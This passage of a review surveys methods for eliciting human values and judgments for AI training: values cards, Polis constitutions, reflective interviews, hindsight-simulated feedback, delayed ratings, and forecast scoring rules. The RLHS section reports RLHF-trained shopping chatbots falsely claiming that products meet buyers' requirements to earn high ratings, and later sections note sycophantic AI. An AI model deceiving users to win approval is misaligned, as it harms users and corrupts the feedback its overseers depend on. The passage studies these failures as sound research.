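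Judging which card is wiser is a pairwise comparison, so it doesn't record how much wiser one card is or why people said yes. But it has advantages over asking which of two chatbot answers is better. The question specifies a context, the researchers have defined "wiser", and people are comparing reasons for an answer instead of the answers.

On the other hand, these comparisons come with a story that favors one side, unlike ordinary comparisons. GPT-4 could just as easily write the opposite story, about someone who follows every new interest, finishes nothing and discovers the value of discipline. If participants said yes to both stories, their votes would reflect the writing more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, but they didn't test stories in both directions.

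They also point out that the graph contained only one small cycle, such as A being wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. This suggests that the judgments were consistent, but there would also be few cycles if GPT-4 tended to write its stories in the same direction. There were also few votes per arrow, since 500 people judged three stories each and the graph has 100 arrows, which is at most 15 votes per arrow on average.

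### What people approved of

Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said its position was fair.

An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. This is a separate claim, because someone can think the process was fair and still prefer their own card.

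This level of approval matters because people who distrust the process would have little reason to accept a model based on it. But it doesn't show that the cards are accurate. Participants may have been generous because the chatbot had just spent several minutes politely interviewing them and revising their card until they accepted it.

Some cards may also be general enough to suit almost anyone. When participants chose values that would be wise for their own request, they picked cards from other requests about as often as cards from the same one (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. The pattern may partly arise because the system favored showing cards similar to the participant's own. But if the cards are just general, people may approve of ones that reveal little about their own values. Researchers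 could test this by showing participants a stranger's card as if it were theirs and counting how many accept it.

Participants also hadn't seen how a model trained on the graph would behave, because the researchers hadn't trained one yet.

### Voting on short statements

Anthropic had already tried a simpler way to collect the public's values, called Collective Constitutional AI (2023). It builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a short list of written principles, called the constitution, and the final model is trained on those comparisons. In the collective version, members of the US public helped write the principles on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The process favors statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree.

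Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the results as too vague and too mixed. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." The first is close to a matter of taste and the second is a policy, and neither shows what its supporters care about. Requiring broad support can make the problem worse, because people agree most easily on statements that mean little. For example, one resulting principle was to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

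Another problem is that the constitution doesn't specify when each principle applies. To illustrate this, Klingefjord and colleagues used a conversation with a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. They asked Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, to pick the most relevant principle at each turn. It picked one about not appearing to give medical advice, then one about supporting life, liberty and personal security. GPT-4, using values cards, had more specific guidance. However, one of the researchers wrote the parent's side of the conversation, and the two methods used different models, so the comparison isn't a fair test.

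For a broader comparison, the researchers ran two Polis votes of their own, each with 300 Americans. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation rated it higher than Polis participants rated Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether they trusted the process. This is better evidence, although the researchers had invented Moral Graph Elicitation.

Voting still has advantages. People write the statements in their own words, so nobody has to trust a chatbot's summary. Voting is also cheaper, and anyone can understand how the votes were counted. A vote shows how many people support or oppose a statement, which a company needs to know if it claims public support for a model's behavior. In the moral graph, a card can win even if few people hold that value, though some would consider that a strength because the wisest view may be rare.

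Voting also gives an answer when people's interests truly conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their method can't settle disputes in which one side has to lose. For these, they suggest using separate models for different groups, or voting.

### What people mean by "truthful"

Another statement in Anthropic's project was that the AI should "remain unbiased and state only proven facts". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) show in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a vote for it could mean several things. They analyzed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described how an AI should behave. The descriptions came from PRISM, which asked participants for two to five sentences before they rated any chatbots.

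Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of people. The next most common, for a friendly and caring AI, came from 23%. Most people who wanted truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who elaborated had different ideas:

| What some people wanted | Where it could conflict with the others |
|---|---|
| All sides of an issue, so that users can decide | Experts may reject one of the sides |
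| Reliable sources or expert consensus | A consensus can leave out minority views |
| Peer-reviewed or fact-checked claims | Many useful ideas haven't been through such checks |
| The truth even if it is unpopular | An idea can be unpopular because it is wrong |

On other questions, people disagreed. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. People also attached conditions that they couldn't express by choosing between two answers, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it.

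These descriptions were short, averaging 40 words, and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The question suggested that people might want different behavior for professional help and storytelling, which may have prompted some of the conditions. Two people independently sorted a sample of the descriptions by the values expressed and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). An interviewer could have asked participants what they meant by "factual", but interviewing 1,500 people would take far more work.

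Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve of the chatbots' responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained errors. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why it helps to ask people what they want as well as which answer they prefer.

### Talking before judging

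Interviews can also help a model predict one person's judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people at a Canadian university whether a computer-controlled character was behaving "respectfully". The character picked apples on a small grid where four characters each owned an orchard.

Participants first explained their opinions of a few examples. A chatbot then guessed the basis for their judgments and suggested other things they might consider, and they responded. It also asked about a case it was especially unsure how to judge. A language model (GPT-3.5) used the whole conversation to predict how each participant would judge new cases.

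People had very different ideas of respect. Some cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while others considered up to seven features of its behavior. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the model's predictions scored 68%, compared with 59% when it had only the examples and explanations. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone will be harmed either way, and the conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

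Talking wasn't always the best use of people's time, though. In the car study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's judgments reached 79%. Those judgments took about 7 minutes at the average speed, while the conversation took 18. In the apple study, the same approach reached only 59%. A newer language model might get more out of the conversations, but these results suggest that collecting judgments can be more efficient than talking when researchers already know which features matter, as they did with the cars.

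*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether reflection changes people's views on how an AI should behave. Five computer science graduate students each picked a difficult request, such as polishing an essay that calls colonization a blessing for indigenous people. They spent about ten minutes ranking four answers, then wrote a specification of the ideal answer and what an AI must get right.

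Next, the students spent about 35 minutes exploring a "conceptual multiverse", a branching map of the decisions behind hundreds of possible answers. For example, when a landlord wants to remove a tenant, the first decision is whether the landlord wants a lawful process, is planning something illegal or is just venting. Later decisions cover what harm could result and whether to refuse. The students marked paths through the map as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, then revised their specifications.

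Two students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the AI to answer a question about skin-whitening products by starting with the harm they do. After exploring the map, the student preferred that it explain the history and the market and ask what the user wanted to know. Two others still wanted the AI to refuse, but one added a consideration and the other an offer of help. The fifth kept their ideal answer and added three considerations. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom explained that "more clarity makes me less confident".

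The study had only five students and no control group, so it can't show that the map caused these changes. All five ranked the answers first, and they might have revised their specifications after another 35 minutes of any relevant thinking. Still, their comments suggest the two tasks led them to consider different questions. One said ranking was mostly about "what would I prefer?", while the map made the student imagine the needs of more people.

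### Do interviews reveal values or create them?

Reflection may help people find the right words for values they already have. But people also construct preferences while answering, and a long conversation gives them plenty of material for this. The interviewer might then record values that didn't exist before the interview.

There is some evidence for both views. In a philosophy task run by Ye and colleagues, one participant found a new reason to fear death, which they said they "wouldn't have brought up" but believed was true. They were as certain of their position as before, so the reason seems to have fitted what they already thought. In the kidney interviews, some people changed their minds simply because the interviewer asked for their reasons.

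However, Blair and colleagues report that the chatbot's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. The interviewers may have similarly influenced the five-year threshold in the kidney interviews. They had told participants that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average, and several participants used those numbers.

The improvement in Blair and colleagues' predictions doesn't show whether the conversation revealed a definition of respect that people already had or gave them a new one. People made the judgments used for testing after the conversation, so they may have been applying the new definition.

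In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that the important distinction is between changes people would endorse on reflection and changes caused by pressure or manipulation. A record of choices can't separate the two, so they propose more structured descriptions of values, including values cards. They acknowledge that this approach is "still mostly theoretical". People who have been talked into a view also usually endorse it, at least for a while, which makes the distinction hard to draw in practice.

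To test whether interviews reveal people's values or help create them, researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers who suggest different considerations, then ask about their values again a few weeks later. If the groups gave similar answers, the interviews were probably revealing something stable. If their answers still followed the suggestions, the interviews had helped create them. None of the interview studies described here ran such an experiment.

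Created values might still be worth having. A hospital writing a kidney policy could reasonably prefer the views people form after hearing the arguments to the views they started with. But the hospital would then have to justify its choice of arguments, because different arguments might have led the same people to a different policy.

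## Rating advice before and after its results are known

People can know what they want and still misjudge whether advice will get it for them. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a store's chatbot recommends one. If the shopper rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, the rating partly reflects a prediction, based on what the chatbot said, that the television will have 8K resolution. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating for recommending an unsuitable television if it makes the television sound suitable.

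In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RLHF rewards both. They propose showing raters an outcome of the advice, simulated by a language model, before asking for a rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The problem may extend well beyond shopping, since *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people generally judge unfinished behavior by imagining how it will turn out.

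### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let a be what the shopper does after hearing the advice, s the facts about the product, and U(s, a) how good the result is for the shopper. There are two ways to estimate how good the result will be:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | advice) × U(s, a)

Hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s, a)

Both are averages over the possible facts. In the first, b(s | advice) is how likely the shopper thinks each possibility is after hearing the advice. In the second, p(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to each possibility without being given the advice.

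Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution. The shopper is 95% sure that the claim is true and buys the television. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the simulator gives a 10% chance that the television has 8K resolution, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

A more convincing lie could push the foresight value almost to 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.80. The chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the shopper to do something else, such as buying a better television or none at all. The simulator must not see the conversation, because the lie might lead it to describe a shopper enjoying an 8K picture.

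Liang and colleagues say the method works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. But the chatbot can still learn to exploit them. If a simulator consistently underestimates a drug's side effects, a chatbot will get more reward for recommending the drug. Raters also still see the conversation, so a friendly manner could affect their ratings even when they know the outcome.

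### Buying a television

In the main experiment, a store offers three products of the same type, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the buyer has to ask about them. The buyer has one absolute requirement, and some listings don't specify whether the product meets it. Liang and colleagues measured how well the buyer did with a score they call true utility:

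- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- 0 for buying nothing
- for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

In one of their examples, the buyer needs 8K resolution and would like to pay as little as possible. The table treats television B as unsuitable because its listing doesn't specify the resolution:

| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
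|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | | | 0 |

A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF said that B had 8K resolution, and the buyer chose B. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. A rater who compared the two conversations immediately would have good reason to prefer the first, because the buyer seems to have got an 8K television for $428 less.

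The training used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, in place of people. The model played the buyer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two stores gave better service. The chatbots being trained were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. "Ordinary RLHF" here therefore means training on an AI rater's immediate judgments. In hindsight training, the same rater was shown how its purchase had turned out before it judged the stores.

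Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings with one common method produced a model that AI buyers rated about 4.9 out of 5, but its average true utility was −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of these buyers must have bought something unsuitable. On average, they would have done better buying nothing. Hindsight training raised the average to 0.18.

Training on shopping alone also affected Llama-3-8B's answers to other questions. Its average accuracy on a set of tests for false statements was 44% before training, 43% after ordinary RLHF and 50% after hindsight training. Hindsight training may therefore have taught the model something more general than how to describe products truthfully.

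### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

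| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally good. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained with ordinary RLHF. This makes sense because shoppers who get truthful answers are usually pleased when they have found something suitable. Immediate ratings are therefore least informative about misleading chatbots, which developers most need to detect.

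The drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is not very surprising, since people had just learned that a product failed a requirement they had been told was absolute. True utility is stronger evidence because it depends on what people bought rather than how they felt about it.

The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were generated in advance, so the results depend on ten sets of answers from each chatbot. This makes them less certain than the sample of 200 participants might suggest. Participants didn't spend their own money or receive a television, and the median participant finished in under five minutes. The hindsight ratings measure how people react to being told an outcome, which may differ from how they react after living with it.

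To check the AI rater, another group of 30 people each chose the store they preferred in ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI every time. This is reassuring, but a rater that agreed with the majority in only 75% of scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

### A harder job for the simulator

When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. So the method doesn't need an especially capable simulator, at least for shopping advice, where the simulator only had to work out whether a product met one stated requirement. Predicting whether a patient will recover after surgery is much harder, and even the surgeon may not know.

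The chatbots are also much less capable than current ones. A better chatbot might mislead people less often, or in ways that are harder to notice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up on how RLHF affects truthfulness, reused the trained Llama models from this experiment, so it doesn't show whether hindsight training would help newer models.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Developers could avoid simulation by asking people again after they have had time to use the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It asked eight people to rate conversations about topics such as homework, shopping and travel, then again when they opened an email that seemed related. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

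Trust fell in 32 of these conversations and rose in 8. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. An immediate rating couldn't have reflected this error, because the participant didn't yet know about it.

The overall decline in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, and if none had really changed, at least one of five independent tests would still appear significant about 23% of the time. An email also didn't prove that someone had acted on the advice. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's flattery, so being asked again may have partly influenced the second ratings. A control group that gave second ratings without learning anything new would help separate the effect of being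 asked from the effect of new information.

A larger study, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), found that enthusiasm for an AI chatbot can fade within two weeks. People first scored the chatbot 6.83 on how likely they were to recommend it, compared with 4.73 in the control group. This gap of 0.86 standard deviations shrank to 0.32 two weeks later. A developer who used only the first scores would have overestimated how much people continued to value the chatbot.

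### What people don't find out

Hindsight can't correct a rating if the person never learns what was wrong. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, a buyer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model did, and the buyer chose it. The racks adjusted as promised, so the buyer had no reason to suspect they had paid $180 too much.

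The rater in this version of the training learned only about the product it had bought. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gave the rater all the relevant information, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher. Simulation has this advantage over waiting for real outcomes, since real buyers seldom find out about everything they didn't buy.

People can also hold a false belief indefinitely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave fewer thumbs up than average when they had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They gave more than average when they had adopted a false belief during the conversation, and most of these people expressed continued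 belief, not regret.

The first result is partly circular, because the AI often identified these conversations by expressions of regret. The second is more worrying for anyone who relies on delayed ratings, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a year later will probably still think the conversation was helpful.

Even people with accurate beliefs can't observe what would have happened without the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice.

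On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the group that had talked about hobbies, and the personal advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with that group. Perhaps people who follow advice also tend to report feeling better. Without the control group, the higher ratings would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked, and no individual's hindsight rating could have shown otherwise.

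Some effects may also be hard to connect with any particular conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. Some of them talked to a sycophantic AI, one that flattered them or agreed too readily. Someone who later found their friends more tiring would have little reason to blame the AI, or to lower their rating of a chat from two weeks earlier.

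### Long delays and different standards

Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as if they had seen every consequence. How far they need to see depends on how much later consequences matter. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, the first year accounts for 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, of the total weight. If each month counts 99% as much, the first year accounts for only 11%. A year of hindsight would be enough to judge a restaurant recommendation but not advice to become a doctor.

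Simulation is most useful for advice whose results take years to appear, because a developer can't wait 20 years to train a chatbot on the results of career advice. The same delay makes these simulations the hardest to check. Researchers could start with decisions whose results arrive within a few months, and test whether ratings of simulated outcomes match the ratings people give after living through the real ones.

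Even a perfect simulator would not settle how good an outcome is. In the store, everyone with the same requirement could agree on whether a television met it. But if a simulator correctly predicts that a new job will bring more money and less time with family, one person may be grateful for the advice to take it and another may regret following it. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring the simulated outcomes to each user's preferences, but the developer would first have to learn those preferences. The job might also change what the person cares about, and then the developer would have to choose between the person's standards before and after taking the advice.

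## Asking for forecasts

A satisfaction rating given right after a conversation contains an implicit prediction about how the advice will turn out. A developer can also ask for a prediction directly, as in "How likely is this patient to be back in the hospital within 30 days?" This question is about what a person believes rather than what they want. A doctor can hope that a patient recovers and still put the chance of recovery at 20%. A month later, the developer can check whether the patient came back and score the doctor's answer.

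### Scoring a belief

Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known one in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is

(forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she reports 0.7, her penalty will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is

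0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If she reports 1.0 instead, she pays nothing if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so she expects to pay 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Hedging at 0.5 would cost her 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected penalty of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part depends only on how uncertain she is. The first part is zero only when she reports what she believes.

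Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, her average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1.0, so she would do best by pretending to be certain. Contests that give a prize only to the top forecaster can cause the same problem, because an extreme forecast may have a better chance of coming first than an honest one, even under Brier's rule.

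A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.21. Another forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. Unlike the first forecaster, she can tell people when to take an umbrella, and her average penalty is only 0.09.

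Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Even if someone is perfectly calibrated, the share of 100 independent "70%" forecasts that come true could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

### Dates that depend on the question

Scoring rewards honesty, but people's beliefs can still depend on how a question is asked. The best evidence of this comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The forecasts are out of date, but AI Impacts assigned different versions of the questions at random, so the answers show how much the wording matters.

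One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups read an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The second date therefore shouldn't be much later than the first, if it is later at all. In all three rounds of the survey, it was at least 69 years later:

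| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%, so these dates aren't the median respondent's. People who think something will never happen can make that year much later. If one person in ten says "never", the average for the other nine has to reach about 56% before the combined average reaches 50%.

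Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or of whether employers would really replace their staff. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may have made full automation seem further away. This survey can't separate these explanations, but a new one could if it gave both groups the same introduction.

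A second comparison is cleaner because everyone read the same definition. Half of the people who answered about tasks gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. The form of the answer changed the judgment, as it does when people choose one bet over another but put a lower price on the bet they chose. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

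In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe another approach. They asked people what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations.

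The effect can be much larger for unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers by combining the questions about tasks and occupations and using medians instead of means. It gives a 50% chance by 2073. Averaging over the wordings produces a single date, but that date reflects the disagreement between the questions as much as anyone's belief.

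AI Impacts has since run a fourth round, with 1,580 researchers in 2024. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Forecasts that have come due

We find out which forecast is right by waiting to see what happens, not by rewording the question. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including some by Todd himself, a writer on AI, with 18 months of events.

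| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
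| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

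If these errors were just noise, they would have gone in both directions. Todd attributes his own partly to doubt that the faster progress of 2024 would last, which often led him to guess halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scoring his forecasts let him find and fix both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

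Mathematics surprised people most. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the September solution holds up, Brier's rule gives these forecasts penalties of 0.04 and 0.49, and gives Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 a penalty of 0.86.

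The ranking of the groups is less certain than the table might suggest. Most of the questions depended on how fast AI improved during the same 18 months, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have looked more accurate than the company leaders, who have products to sell. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

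### Questions that nobody can score

Todd could score these forecasts against published test results and revenue figures. Many important questions about AI can't be checked this way. Forecasters who gave a date of 2116 won't live to collect a prize for accuracy, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to award one.

One solution is to name a judge. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This question will have a clear answer, but the answer will depend partly on Bostrom's standard, which might be higher or lower than other people's.

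Forecasts about the effects of an action are harder to score, because only one action is taken. Karger and colleagues asked economists in 2026 how AI would affect the share of American adults who work or look for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57.0% if it is moderate and 55.0% if it is rapid. At most one of these conditions will come true, so at least two of the forecasts can never be checked. Similarly, when a chatbot advises a patient, nobody can see how the patient would have done with different advice.

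### Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can ever look up the truth. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives the example of ten people who privately choose their favorite of two paintings. Seven choose A and three choose B. Suppose that those who chose A predicted that 80% of the group would agree with them, while those who chose B predicted that 60% would choose A. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share:

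| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting A | 70% | 73.4% | ln(0.700/0.734) = −0.05 |
| Painting B | 30% | 24.6% | ln(0.300/0.246) = 0.20 |

The averages are geometric means, so they don't add up to 100%. Painting B earns the higher score even though fewer people chose it. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to make them carefully.

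Answering honestly is the best strategy because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes B will usually think B is more popular than the rest of the group does. She therefore expects B to be chosen more often than the group predicted, which makes B her best answer. The same reasoning applies to someone who likes A. The proof assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their own opinions. It also requires a large group, because in a group of ten, one person's answer noticeably changes the shares.

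In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method mainly by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so any claim to recognize one was false. People who were paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognize fewer fake items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. The method also removed a common bias in what people say they would contribute to a public good. It might therefore reduce bias in what people say they would pay for better chatbot answers, though nobody seems to have tried this.

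*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies the idea to questions with right answers, where an honest answer can still be false. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that it's Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. "Harrisburg" is therefore more common than predicted, and choosing the surprisingly common answer gives the right one. Across 490 questions, this method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. But it works only if some people know the truth and realize that others don't.

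### Matching other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. A forecaster earns points for coming close to the typical forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, whose answers she can't see. If she thinks they are well informed and trying to be accurate, her best guess about their forecast is usually her own best estimate of the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions whose answers later became known, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The researchers then used the method to forecast how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The method was designed for questions like this, but nobody can check those forecasts directly.

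Forecasters earn points for agreement even when everyone is wrong. A 2010 blog post, The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum*, describes this problem in markets where people bet on each other's opinions. Under pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view but believe others hold it. Each of them does best by betting on the view they reject, so the market price misrepresents what the group thinks.

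Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Suppose a nurse knows that a clinic's vaccine refrigerator is broken, so she believes an outbreak is 60% likely. If she expects the other forecasters to say 20%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 20% too, whereas Brier's rule would reward her for saying 60%.

Todd's comparison suggests that shared error is a serious problem for forecasts about AI. In early 2025, nearly every group underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, an obvious choice for the reference group, were among the furthest off, so forecasters who matched them closely would have received excellent scores for inaccurate forecasts.

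Many people may also have little idea what others think. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to predict how each group would answer questions about whether AI would have subjective experience by a given date. In three of the four combinations, the median prediction was exactly 50%. Some people may have meant it, but 50% is also a natural answer for someone who has no idea.

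### Training on what happened

Researchers can use resolved forecasts to train models as well as to test people. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to estimate the probability of events, with a reward that depended on what happened. It became about as accurate as o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and was better calibrated. No human scored its answers, so it couldn't earn a higher reward just by sounding convincing.

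The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. Most of them are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents probably now match skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard test. In a Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

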